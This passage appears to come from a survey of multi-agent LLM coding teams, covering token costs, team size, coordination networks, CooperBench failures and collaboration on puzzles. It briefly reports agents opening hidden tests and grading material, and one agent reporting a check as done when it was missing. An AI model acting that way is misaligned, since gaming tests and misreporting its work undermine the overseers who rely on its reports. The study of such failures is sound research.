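Input made up 53.9 percent of all tokens and output 24.4 percent. The remaining 21.6 percent was reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers. Salim and colleagues see the roughly 2:1 ratio of input to output tokens as evidence of a "communication tax", the tokens used to pass context between agents. According to the survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), the term comes from AgentTaxo, an earlier study that found ratios of 2:1 to 3:1 in MetaGPT and two other multi-agent systems.

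Coding agents read far more than they write even when they work alone. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, logged eight models, each working alone on 500 real programming problems and attempting each problem four times. Input accounted for most of the tokens and most of the cost because the harness resent the whole conversation to the model at every step. A high share of input is therefore normal for coding agents and is poor evidence of how much a team communicates.

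Input tokens are also cheaper than output tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-5*, a page for developers, lists prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If OpenAI bills reasoning as output, a million tokens in ChatDev's proportions would cost about $0.67 for the input and $4.60 for the rest, so input would be about an eighth of the bill. In longer sessions, input can cost more in total than output. Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reread so much cached input, meaning text the provider had already processed, that it cost more than the output even though providers discount it steeply.

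A token total also doesn't show which tokens were necessary. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, had a language model mark passages that an agent could have left out, such as a plan it had already stated or a second reading of an unchanged file. Deleting such passages while agents were running removed 41 to 46 percent of their reasoning and left the agents' results on two benchmarks largely the same. Repetition in a team's log may therefore come from how individual agents work rather than from their working as a team.

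### Tokens per agent and tokens per job

ChatDev's roles are fixed, so its logs can't show what happens as a team grows. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* reports token use for ten team sizes from 1 to 32 agents. Each team had to build one of eight small web applications, among them an online shop, a library system and a birthday reminder. The roles (product manager, architect, engineer and project manager), their prompts and the model, Moonshot's kimi-k2-turbo-preview, stayed the same throughout. The study compares team sizes by the average number of tokens per agent,

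T_p(n) = T_t(n)/n

where T_t(n) is the total that a team of n agents uses.

As teams grew, this average fell and then rose. It was lowest at eight agents for five of the applications, at six for a cinema-ticket system, and at 7.9 and 8.2 on smoothed curves for the other two. Versions built with three different web frameworks had similar minima. The study calls the team size with the lowest average the "optimal agent population" and attributes the rise in larger teams to coordination.

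Whoever orders the program pays for all the tokens the team uses. That total rose with team size for all eight applications, so a single agent cost the least.

An invented example shows how the average can fall while the total rises. Suppose that a team uses, in thousands of tokens,

T_t(n) = 640 + 100n + 10n²

The 640 covers work done once, whatever the team size, such as writing the requirements and the design. Each agent uses another 100 to read its instructions and the code, and coordination uses 10n². The average per agent is 640/n + 100 + 10n, which is lowest at n = √(640/10) = 8.

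| Agents | Total tokens (thousands) | Tokens per agent (thousands) | Total compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 750 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 880 | 440 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 300 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 2,080 | 260 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 4,800 | 300 | 6.4 |
| 32 | 14,080 | 440 | 18.8 |

A team of eight agents uses the fewest tokens per agent, but its total is about 2.8 times what one agent uses to finish the same job. The average per agent falls as long as each new agent adds fewer tokens than the current average. The eighth agent adds 250,000 tokens, which lowers the average slightly, and the ninth adds 270,000, which raises it.

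The team size at the minimum depends as much on the fixed number of tokens used for requirements and design as on coordination. If that number were four times as large, 2,560 instead of 640, the minimum would move from 8 agents to 16. Coordination would use the same number of tokens as before at each team size, but every team would use more tokens in total.

The measured curves give some evidence that total token use grows faster than team size in large teams. The average per agent rises beyond about eight agents, so 16 agents use more than twice as many tokens as eight. *ENPIRE* (2026) reports a similar pattern for groups of coding agents that improve robot control programs. Their token use grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four and rose sharply at eight, although the larger groups reached a successful program sooner.

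Coordination is less clearly the cause of the rise in token use for the web applications. The study counts all tokens together, so it cannot isolate those used for coordination, a limitation stated in the paper. Larger teams may also use more tokens because they write a lot of unnecessary code, for example when 32 agents build a birthday reminder.

A useful team size also depends on whether the extra tokens lead to better applications or faster development, but the study doesn't report how quality or development time changed with team size. Eight agents is not a general limit. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave teams six hours to rebuild large programs, and average test scores kept rising up to 128 agents.

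### The Surgical Team Model

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks proposed organising programmers like a surgical team, in which one person does the critical work and specialists assist. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* adapts this into a design for agents called the Surgical Team Model. A coordinator agent directs specialist agents in areas such as architecture, coding and testing. The specialists contact each other directly only when their parts depend on one another, so the number of communication channels should grow roughly in proportion to the size of the team instead of its square.

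The researchers compared this design with MetaGPT and, separately, with Claude Code on five web applications. They used another model, moonshot-v1-8k, for these tests. They measured quality by the share of required functions that worked.

| Comparison | Required functions completed | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical Team Model | 84% | 7,637 | 136 s |
| MetaGPT | 51% | 1,896 | 24 s |
| Surgical Team Model, second comparison | 85.7% | 7,437 | 215 s |
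| Claude Code | 82.0% | 7,280 | 160 s |

The Surgical Team Model used four times as many tokens as MetaGPT and took almost six times as long to achieve its large advantage. It also produced 2.7 times as many lines of working code, so MetaGPT might have narrowed the gap with more tokens and time.

The 3.7-percentage-point lead over Claude Code is too small to mean much. Both comparisons used the same five applications, but the Surgical Team Model's scores differed between them by far more than that. Its equipment-borrowing system scored 78 percent in one and 100 percent in the other, and its commodity-inventory system scored 88 percent and 74.3 percent.

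One of the five applications also has a large effect on the average token counts and build times. The results list 1,174 tokens for both systems on that application, which is probably a misprint, since that is very few tokens for the 861 lines of working code in the Surgical Team Model's program. Without that application, both averages rise to about 9,000 tokens and remain close. It also accounts for most of the difference in time, because the Surgical Team Model took 463 seconds to build it. On the other four, the Surgical Team Model averaged 152 seconds and Claude Code averaged 143.

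None of these tests varies the number of agents in the Surgical Team Model, so they can't show whether its coordination overhead grows more slowly than that of a team without a coordinator, as it was designed to do.

### Recording a run as a network

*When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) turns the log of each run into a network that shows who communicated with whom, which token totals don't show. The nodes are the agents and the files they used. A message links the sender to the recipient, a write links the agent to the file, and a read links the file to the agent. Each link has a time, a size and an estimated number of tokens.

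In the web shop, the pricing agent might write the format of `apply_discount` into a file that the checkout agent and the testing agent then read. The network would have one link into the file and two out of it. With direct messages, it would have one link from the pricing agent to each of the other two. Treating files as nodes makes it possible to compare these two ways of passing the same information. The network includes every message, but it omits any file that an agent opens through the command line instead of the harness's file tools.

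Destefanis and Aste used two small Python tasks. In the distributed task, the team writes one function that processes orders. The specification has four parts (the result format, the rules for valid orders, the discounts and the sort order), and no agent in a team receives all of them or learns who has the others. In the chained task, the program has four steps in series, and each agent owns one or more consecutive steps. An agent knows what each of its steps has to do and which step comes just before it, but the agents have to agree on how the steps fit together. Destefanis and Aste also used chains of eight and sixteen steps to give larger teams enough work.

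Teams had up to eight agents in the main experiments and up to sixteen on the longest chain. In some teams, one agent's prompt named it the coordinator. Some teams could use shared files freely, some had to use them for all coordination, and some could write only the finished program. In some versions of the tasks, two agents received contradictory rules, for example on whether an order with a quantity of zero is valid. A fixed test suite graded every program. The main collection has 1,902 runs, nearly all in sets of ten or more runs with identical settings. All of them used Claude Code with the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

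### How messages grow with the team

In one set of runs on the distributed task, teams of two sent 6.1 messages on average, teams of four 28.5 and teams of eight 71.3. All 30 programs passed their tests, so pass rates alone would have shown no difference between the team sizes.

Destefanis and Aste summarise such growth with an exponent k, where the number of messages among n agents is roughly proportional to nᵏ. Doubling the team doubles the messages if k is 1 and quadruples them if k is 2. On the chained task, k was 1.92, close to the value of 2 expected from a simple count of channels.

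Each pair of agents exchanged fewer messages as teams grew. On the distributed task, an agent sent each colleague about three messages in a team of two and 1.27 in a team of eight. Many pairs exchanged a first message early in the run and little afterwards, while a smaller number kept communicating. In one set of runs, 90 percent of the pairs that ever communicated had done so within the first fifth of the period between the first and last message. In a repeat of those runs, teams of eight took three fifths of that period to reach 90 percent. Destefanis and Aste call this pattern an early round of introductions, but they inferred it from the timing and number of messages, not their content.

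Some of the growth came from agents with nothing to do. The distributed task has only four parts, so in a team of eight, half of the agents had no part of the specification. These idle agents had to ask the others for everything, and they sent 62 percent of all messages, an average of 13.7 each, compared with 8.4 for the agents that had a part. Mieczkowski and colleagues observed similar messages from idle agents. In both experiments, a harness that stopped agents without work would have saved tokens with no obvious downside.

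The longest chain avoids this problem because, with sixteen agents, each agent owns one of the sixteen steps. On this chain, teams of four sent an average of 21.4 messages, teams of eight 47.0 and teams of sixteen 46.8. Messages to a single agent fell from an average of 34.6 in teams of eight to 12.2 in teams of sixteen, while broadcasts, which go to the whole team, rose from 12.3 to 34.0. In 12 of the 20 runs with sixteen agents, the team sent only broadcasts.

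Destefanis and Aste conclude that adding agents to the largest teams no longer increases the number of messages sent. But the amount of reading can still grow, because a broadcast goes to the whole team. If each direct message has one reader and every colleague reads every broadcast, the average team of eight reads 34.6 + 12.3 × 7, or about 121 messages, and the average team of sixteen reads 12.2 + 34.0 × 15, or about 522. By this estimate, reading more than quadruples as the team doubles, even though the number of messages sent stays about the same. Agents would read less if they skipped some broadcasts or if broadcasts were shorter.

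The task strongly influenced which agents talked to each other. Destefanis and Aste counted two agents as lasting partners if one sent the other at least two messages. In teams of eight, the average agent had 5.5 lasting partners out of a possible seven on the distributed task, and three on the chained task. In teams of sixteen on the longest chain, the average was 0.28 out of fifteen. Both cases from the theory of team size therefore occur in practice. Agents that share one specification come close to all talking to each other, while agents that need to agree only with their neighbours can have few partners however large the team is.

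### Shared files instead of messages

On the distributed task, teams required to coordinate through files produced fewer output tokens than teams that were free to choose their method, by about 25 percent with four agents and 42 percent with eight. At list prices, the output of an eight-agent run would cost about $2.50 instead of $4.30. Agents that were free to choose had been sending each colleague the same information in separate messages, which one file could replace.

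The agents also reread less. A team of eight processed about 10.5 million tokens of cached context per run when it could choose, and 6.6 million when it had to use files. The dollar figures leave out this reading, so they understate both the cost of a run and the savings.

On the chained task, the same requirement increased output tokens by 17 percent with four agents and 10 percent with eight. These teams already passed most of their work through files, since each step reads what the previous one produced. The requirement made them write more files about their coordination. With sixteen agents, it raised token use from 333,000 to 578,000 per run, and every run succeeded with or without it.

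A developer could use such logs to choose a rule for a particular job. If the logs show agents repeating the same information to one agent after another, a shared file should save tokens, but requiring agents to write more shared files is likely to waste tokens if they already work from them.

### Naming a coordinator

Telling one agent it was the coordinator had no reliable effect. Messages did not concentrate on that agent or any other. Destefanis and Aste had expected a coordinator to help when two agents held contradictory rules, because somebody had to settle the conflict. With four agents and free use of files, 8 of 10 teams with a coordinator succeeded, compared with 12 of 20 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

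Agents in some runs had opened the hidden tests and other grading material, so Destefanis and Aste repeated the most important eight-agent runs with that material out of reach. On the version with contradictory rules, 69 of 91 teams without a coordinator succeeded, as did 69 of 93 with one. Agents again shifted from messages to files when the rules required it.

Success is an imperfect measure of how well a team resolved the contradiction, because the tests accepted only one of the two rules and no agent knew which. A team could settle the dispute in an orderly way and still fail by choosing the other rule.

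The coordinator in this result was also one in name only, with no more powers than the other agents, who could ignore it. A centre of communication does form when the harness gives one agent control over the work. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, studied teams with such an orchestrator, which they call the lead. When all agents could also message each other, 84 percent of the messages in teams of the strongest model went to the lead, and only 4 percent passed between workers.

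With the extra messages, scores stayed about the same for the two stronger models and fell by 4.4 to 7.1 points for the weakest. Most messages were progress reports to a lead that would receive each worker's result anyway.

### An interface that no agent owned

The clearest failure in Destefanis and Aste's logs happened on the eight-step chain, a program that produces invoices. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine out of ten runs, but teams of eight, with one agent per step, failed in all ten.

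Every failure occurred between the last two steps. The agent responsible for step seven, which computes the tax, had instructions to pass on the amount unrounded. The agent responsible for step eight, which formats the invoices, had instructions to round every figure once at the end. With a subtotal of 10.004 euros and tax of 2.004 euros, for example, rounding each amount before adding gives a total of 12.00, while rounding after adding gives 12.01. In the smaller teams, one agent owned both steps and could see both instructions. In teams of eight, each step had its own agent, which had only the instruction for that step, and neither agent was responsible for making sure the two instructions were compatible.

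This is a semantic conflict, like the one in the web shop. The two agents there didn't notice that there was anything to decide, whereas all ten teams of eight discussed rounding and still didn't settle it. They sent more messages than the teams of four, so more communication didn't help. An explicit owner for the boundary between the two steps might have helped.

The ten failures are best read as one problem that occurred ten times. On the sixteen-step chain, all 20 teams of sixteen succeeded when they could use files freely, so giving each agent a single step doesn't always make a team fail. The number of boundaries between agents matters less than whether any boundary splits a decision that has to be made in one place.

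The network shows that the seventh and eighth steps had different owners, but Destefanis and Aste also needed the specification, the failed tests and the text of the conversations to find the cause.

### How much repeated runs differ

In the main experiments, Destefanis and Aste collected the runs of teams without a coordinator twice, with identical prompts and the same model, but collected the runs on the longer chains only once. On the chained task, the exponents for the growth in messages were nearly the same in the two collections, at 1.92 and 1.93. On the distributed task, the exponent was 1.76 in one collection and 2.44 in the other. An exponent of 1.76 means that a team of eight sends about 11 times as many messages as a team of two, and 2.44 means about 29 times as many. Chance variation between runs within each collection is too small to explain this difference.

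Individual settings varied even more. In one case, ten runs averaged 31.4 messages and another ten with the same settings averaged 2.0. Destefanis and Aste found the largest differences where the task left agents the most freedom to organise themselves. Agents can piece together a specification in many ways, whereas the order of the steps in a chain largely determines which agents need to contact each other.

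Token use also varies between runs of a single agent. Bai and colleagues found that, across four runs on the same problem, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times the lowest. The runs that used more tokens were not reliably more accurate, and they contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. One run per team size is therefore too few to determine a curve. This is a particular weakness of the Kimi study, which reports minima as precise as 7.9 and 8.2 agents without stating how often it repeated each run.

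The logs also cover few models and only small tasks. The ChatDev runs used GPT-5, the runs with up to 32 agents used one Kimi model, and the network study used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may organise themselves differently. As in the experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues, messages may have taken up a larger share of the work than they would on large projects. But the studies may also understate the overhead, because a new program of a few hundred lines has few interfaces and no old code for agents to misunderstand. On harder tasks, in which agents had to rebuild complete programs, Samway and colleagues found that teams scored higher than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much.

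## Experiments with two to four agents: the errors that cooperation adds

In controlled experiments, researchers can give the same work to one agent and to a small team. If the team scores lower, dividing the work has probably added errors. This comparison is needed because a team's log shows how many tokens it used, but not how well one agent would have done the same job.

### Two features in one codebase

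*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 programming tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. Each task has a repository and two features to add. The researchers wrote the features, the tests and a reference solution for each feature. The features are small, and the average reference solution changes 52 lines, usually in one or two files. In 77.3 percent of tasks, the two reference solutions conflict. The researchers also wrote combined solutions that pass all the tests, so the features themselves are compatible.

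In the cooperative setting, each of two agents sees only its own feature. The agents work at the same time on separate copies of the project and can't see each other's files. They can send each other messages in ordinary English at any time, and a message reaches the recipient at its next step. When both have finished, the harness merges their changes and runs both test suites. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes both. In the solo setting, one agent gets both features, so there is nothing to merge.

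| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |
| All five | 32% | 17% | 46% |

The relative losses follow from the published counts of solved tasks. They differ from the abstract, in which Khatua and colleagues write that agents do 30 percent worse on average when they cooperate, and slightly from the introduction, which puts the two leading models around 50 percent below their solo scores. The 30 percent isn't a difference in percentage points, because the average fall is 15 points. A separate calculation in the paper, with every level of difficulty weighted equally, gives a loss of 41 percent. The abstract of the revised version, presented at a conference in October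 2026, says "at least 30%", which is true but low. The paper's senior author, Diyi Yang, came closer in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), saying that the best agents lose nearly half their capability when they share work.

The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that it was narrower on easy tasks because these leave agents more effort to spare for coordination. The narrower gap on the hardest tasks can be explained by how the researchers measured difficulty. They counted how many models failed alone, so solo agents rarely succeeded on these tasks and cooperation could lower the success rate only slightly.

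A pair can also fail because one agent can't write its feature. In the revised version of their paper, Khatua and colleagues therefore looked at pairs in which each agent could solve its own feature alone. The best models still failed about half the time. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since an agent that solves a problem once can fail it on the next attempt, but chance is unlikely to explain all of them.

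### Why messages prevented conflicts but not failures

Agents spent between 3 and 20 percent of their steps on messages, depending on the model. Khatua and colleagues repeated the test with the messaging tool switched off. GPT-5 solved 27.9 percent of tasks with or without the tool, and none of the five models showed a statistically significant difference.

Yet messages clearly reduced merge conflicts for most of the models. Pairs that planned in their first turn had conflicts in 29.4 percent of runs, against 51.5 percent for pairs that didn't. (This is a correlation. Features that are easy to keep apart may also be easier to plan.)

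Part of the explanation is in the harness. If an ordinary Git merge didn't produce a working program, the harness tried a union merge, which keeps both sides' lines wherever they clash. If that failed too, it used a small language model trained to clean up trivial conflicts. The paper's appendix gives the success rate after each step:

| Merge method | GPT-5, no messages | GPT-5, messages | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no messages | Claude Sonnet 4.5, messages |
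|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git merge only | 13.9% | 20.4% | 12.3% | 16.7% |
| Plus union merge | 26.7% | 26.6% | 26.8% | 24.9% |
| Plus trained model | 27.9% | 27.9% | 27.3% | 25.9% |

With Git alone, exchanging messages raised GPT-5's success rate by almost half. This advantage disappeared with the union merge, which automatically resolved the kind of conflicts that the agents had used messages to avoid. A team that relies on plain Git would therefore benefit more from messages than the headline result suggests.

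The failures that remained were mostly not about which lines to edit. Khatua and colleagues traced one of them in Jinja2, a library that fills in text templates. Its `groupby` filter sorts items into groups, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option called `case_sensitive`, which decides whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same value. The other had to add an option called `reverse`, which puts the groups in descending order. Both options belong in the same function signature:

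```python
# Simplified: what the merged function needed
def groupby(value, attribute, default=None,
            case_sensitive=False, reverse=False):
    ...

# What the second agent reported
# default=None, case_sensitive=True
```

The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words. They agreed on which lines to work on (1161 to 1230), who would edit first, and where the second option would go. To avoid a conflict, the second agent put both options into its own version. It then announced that `case_sensitive` would default to `True`. The correct default was `False`, and neither agent caught the mistake.

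Khatua and colleagues conclude that a single message stating the exact default would have prevented the failure. That may be optimistic, because by their own account the first agent had mentioned, at least in passing, that the default should be `False` to match the library's `sort` filter. The second agent never confirmed this, and the mention had no effect on what that agent reported.

### Broken promises and wrong expectations

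Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand to find the underlying causes. They attributed 42 percent to problems with expectation, 32 percent to problems with commitment and 26 percent to problems with communication.

In an expectation failure, an agent has heard its partner's plan but carries on as if the partner's code won't exist. In one run, an agent said it would call a function that its partner was adding. The partner said exactly where the function would go, but the merge still failed. In a commitment failure, an agent doesn't do what it promised. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it as done, but the check was missing after the merge. In a communication failure, agents don't share information they need to work together. One agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and got no answer, so both continued with their own assumptions.

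With 50 runs, these shares correspond to 21, 16 and 13 cases, too few to be sure of the order.

Before this, GPT-5 had labelled the visible symptoms in all the failed runs. Its labels matched those of human experts in 48 of the 50 runs the experts checked. The most common symptoms were duplicated work (33.2 percent) and incompatible designs (29.7 percent), followed by repetitive messages (14.7 percent) and unanswered questions (8.7 percent). These are shares of coordination failures only; under the rubric, a failure counted as an ordinary coding error if the conversation held no evidence of a misunderstanding.

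Khatua and colleagues suspect that the problem comes partly from training, which teaches models to distrust claims they can't verify. That distrust is sensible with a user who may be trying to mislead them but unhelpful with a partner on another branch. In the paper's examples, however, too much trust looks like at least as big a problem as too little. The partner of the agent with the missing check believed the tick mark and built on it, and in the Jinja2 case both agents relied on status messages.

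In the successful runs, the agents' agreements were more exact. One agent wrote that it would edit lines 68 to 84 of a file, and the other answered that it would insert its code after line 84. Another agent proposed two complete ways to divide the work, each specifying who would write which class and who would edit the shared file, and asked its partner to pick one. Such agreements were rare, but nobody had prompted the agents to make them.

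### Three and four agents

In a smaller test on 46 tasks, Khatua and colleagues increased the number of agents. The success rate fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four.

Coordination may not explain all of this decline. The paper doesn't state whether each added agent also brought an added feature, but that seems likely, since the paper describes the cooperative setting as unchanged and every agent in that setting has its own feature. A team of four would then have to get four features right instead of two, and would fail more often even if coordination got no harder.

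If features succeed independently and are equally likely to work, a 68.6 percent chance that two both work implies about an 83 percent chance for each (√0.686). The chance that all of them work would then fall to about 57 percent with three features (0.83³) and 47 percent with four (0.83⁴).

| Agents | Measured success | Predicted from the number of features alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.6% | 68.6% (starting point) |
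| 3 | 46.5% | 57% |
| 4 | 30.0% | 47% |

By this estimate, having more features to get right explains more than half of the 39-point drop from two agents to four, and worsening coordination explains the remaining 17 points or so. The independence assumption is crude because features from the same library probably tend to succeed or fail together. If they do, the prediction should be higher and coordination would account for more of the drop. The sample is also small, and none of the three percentages is a whole number of tasks out of 46, so the averages must involve repeated runs or weighting. The test is reasonable evidence that four agents with overlapping features do worse than two, but poor evidence of how much worse.

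### Failures in role pipelines

The agents in CooperBench were equals with no fixed roles. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined seven existing multi-agent frameworks, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, which arrange agents with set roles in a pipeline. Human annotators read about 150 run logs and refined a list of failure types until they could apply it consistently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The resulting taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure types. A language model then applied it to a larger collection of logs.

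The types fall into three groups. Faults in the system's design made up a little over two fifths of the failures. They include agents ignoring their role, repeating finished steps or failing to recognize when to stop. Roughly a third of the failures came from misalignment between agents, such as when one withholds information another needs, disregards what another wrote, or guesses when it should have asked. The rest, a little over a fifth, were checking failures, such as stopping too early or approving a faulty result.

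Role pipelines include reviewers and testers to catch the last group of faults, but these agents add little if they test the wrong thing. In one run, ChatDev's agents accepted a chess program after superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, without checking that it followed the rules of chess.

MAST can't show how many of these failures a team adds, because all the logs came from teams and a lone agent can also repeat steps or stop too early. The middle group is the most specific to teams.

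### Puzzles that neither agent can solve alone

In CooperBench, an agent could in principle finish its feature without talking to anyone. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs that had to talk, because each agent received only part of a puzzle. The 32 kinds of puzzle fall into three families. In spatial puzzles, the agents must find a route, for example through a maze in which each agent sees only about half of the squares. In relational puzzles, they must work out links in a network, such as who is whose ancestor. In constraint puzzles, they must find an arrangement, such as a meeting schedule, that satisfies a set of rules.

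Each of eleven models worked with a copy of itself 50 times on each kind of puzzle, exchanging messages up to 50 times per attempt. Answers earned a score between 0 and 1, with partial credit. The collaboration tax is the score of one agent working alone with the complete puzzle minus the pair's score. Sun and colleagues also express it as a percentage of the solo score.

| Puzzle family | One agent, complete puzzle | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each | Average relative loss |
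|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 44% |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 24% |
| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 15% |

The third column gives the results for a single agent that received both partial views, in the same form as the pair, and had to combine them itself. It did almost as well as with the complete puzzle. Combining the views therefore accounts for little of the loss, and 80 to 86 percent of it appears only when the views are split between two agents.

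In pairs, the weakest models lost about half of their solo score, while the strongest lost much less. GPT-5 scored 0.994 alone and 0.932 with a copy of itself, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.945 to 0.869. On constraint puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better as pairs than alone. With a weak partner, the small model GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5 scored only between 0.71 and 0.76, depending on which agent spoke first.

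CooperBench also tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lost 42 and 45 percent there, compared with 6 and 8 percent on the puzzles. CooperBench gives no partial credit, so the scales differ, but the contrast suggests that strong models can exchange facts in a conversation fairly well. In programming, agents also work for long stretches between messages and make edits that their partners can't see, which probably causes most of the loss.

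### Four stages at which a conversation fails

Sun and colleagues describe four things that a successful pair does, roughly in this order, and give an example of a pair that failed at each.

1. Grounding: every claim comes from something one of the agents can actually see. In a street-map puzzle, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent swapped rows and columns when it listed the walls on its own map. Its partner never questioned the list, and the invented walls ended up in the agreed route.
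2. Querying: at least one agent asks the other for a specific fact. Two GPT-4o mini agents took turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle and never asked for one. They got 1 of 12 entries right.
3. Integration: before proposing an answer, an agent writes down the combined picture. Two DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents in a maze agreed on a first move and then ended the conversation, without ever putting their maps together.
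4. Re-derivation: the other agent works through the answer again before accepting it. One DeepSeek-V4-Pro agent drew a combined map with a wall on a certain square, described the same square as open a few lines later, and declared the puzzle solved in that very message. Its partner had no chance to object.

In 67 percent of the failed runs, at least two of these steps were missing, and in 13 percent the pair did all four. A language model assigned the labels, which matched those of a panel of four experts fairly well on the first three steps and less well on re-derivation.

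Adding an instruction for each stage to the agents' prompts recovered about 38 percent of the loss, give or take 14 percentage points. The absolute gain is less clear, because the score rises by 0.079 in the paper's main results but by only 0.037, from 0.402 to 0.439, in its appendix. In CooperBench, by contrast, better prompts helped only marginally.

Sun and colleagues tested no programming tasks, but they sketch how the stages might apply to programming. Querying, for instance, would mean asking a partner what its function returns instead of guessing from its name. In the web shop, the checkout agent would ask whether `apply_discount` expects 10 or 0.10.

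### How much depends on the design of the test

Khatua and colleagues chose features that touch the same code. A sensible orchestrator would often give both features to one agent, so the 46 percent loss is not an estimate of the loss in a well-divided project. Agents on GitHub seem to conflict less often. Xu and colleagues found textual conflicts in 19.8 percent of simultaneous pull requests from the same product, whereas 77.3 percent of the reference solutions in CooperBench conflicted.

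CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) reports a series of small tests of the effect of this overlap, using GPT-5.5, a newer model. On the 14 task pairs with the most shared code among those considered, one agent solved 5. Two agents working in sequence, with the second starting from the first one's finished code, also solved 5. When a planner split the work among parallel agents, they solved only 2. On a controlled job whose parts were separate, parallel agents took about half the time and both features worked.

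Across 28 pairs, the same report found seven cases in which a parallel team got a feature wrong that a lone agent had got right, and no such cases for sequential teams. Sequential agents sometimes broke the feature their predecessor had just finished, but apparently never one that the lone agent had got right. Working in sequence thus avoided the added errors on overlapping code but gave up the time that parallel work can save. These results come from single runs on a few pairs, and other results in the report changed noticeably when the sample doubled from 10 pairs to 20.

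Another objection is that the agents worked in separate workspaces, while many real teams share a repository. Separation makes coordination harder, because agents that can't see each other's code have to take each other's word for it, but it doesn't make these tasks impossible to share. According to the revised paper by Khatua and colleagues, pairs of people solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten.

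Some of the tasks may also be faulty. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, excluded 183 of the 652 pairs from their evaluation as broken. If GPT-5 solved none of those pairs, excluding them would raise its score to about 67 percent alone and 39 percent in cooperation, and the relative loss would still be 42 percent.

### Results with newer models

The original CooperBench test used models from 2025. In May 2026, the CooperBench project reran nearly the full set with GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex (CooperBench, 2026). This time the two agents shared a Git server, so they could fetch each other's changes. Another setting added a lead agent, a shared task list and a shared notepad.

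| Setting | Tasks solved | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two equal agents with shared Git | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| Lead and one other agent, task list and notepad | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

Equal agents now lost about 8 percent of the solo score, a difference that chance could explain. The model, the agent software and the access to Git had all changed since January, so it is hard to say which change reduced the loss. The software clearly matters, because on a subset of 50 tasks the same model solved 56 percent alone and 42 percent in a pair when it ran in a simpler program called mini-swe-agent, but 54 percent alone and 50 percent in a pair when it ran in Codex.

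Shared Git also produced a new kind of error. CooperBench describes cases in which the agents copied from each other until one of the features was gone. Both agents submitted identical code in 32 percent of the pairs, but this can't always have been a failure. Only 13 percent of pairs merged cleanly, yet 51 percent passed, so in many of the pairs that didn't merge cleanly, at least one agent's version must already have contained both features.

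The team with a lead did better than a single agent, but it wasn't faster. The other agent finished after about two minutes, and the lead then needed about two more to combine the two features and rerun the tests. The experiment didn't record token counts, so it can't show whether the extra five or six points were worth the extra computation.

Claude Opus 4.6, also a 2026 model, still did much worse as a pair of equal agents than as a single agent. On 47 tasks, Du and colleagues report 26 successes for one agent and 13 for the benchmark's standard peer team. Their own agent team, whose harness enforces rules drawn from earlier failures, had 28. Newer models have therefore not eliminated the loss from working as peers, although GPT-5.5's results suggest that a good harness can make it small.

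Teams may also help less as models improve. *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark in which the harness enforces separate roles, found that teams improved results where single agents struggled and worsened them where single agents already performed well. Some of this could be a statistical effect, since a lone agent's worst results are partly bad luck that any second attempt would tend to correct. But if the pattern holds, a team's advantage on tasks as small as CooperBench's will shrink as single agents improve, and the case for using teams will depend on jobs too large for one agent.

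## Experiments at equal budgets: teams against a single agent

Teams usually use more tokens than a single agent, and extra tokens can improve a result without any teamwork. If four agents beat one while using four times as many tokens, the gain may come from teamwork or the extra tokens.

In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran pipelines of three, five and seven agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands in a terminal. With GPT-5-mini, the success rate rose from 29.6 percent for a single agent to 34.8 percent for five agents, then fell to 31.5 percent for seven, largely because many more attempts ran out of time. The five agents produced about 2.4 times as many output tokens as the single agent. The single agent solved different tasks in different runs, and over three runs it solved 38 of the 89 (43 percent)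 at least once. Three attempts by one agent would use somewhat more tokens than one attempt by the team of five, but could solve more tasks if someone can tell which attempts worked.

### How to make the budgets equal

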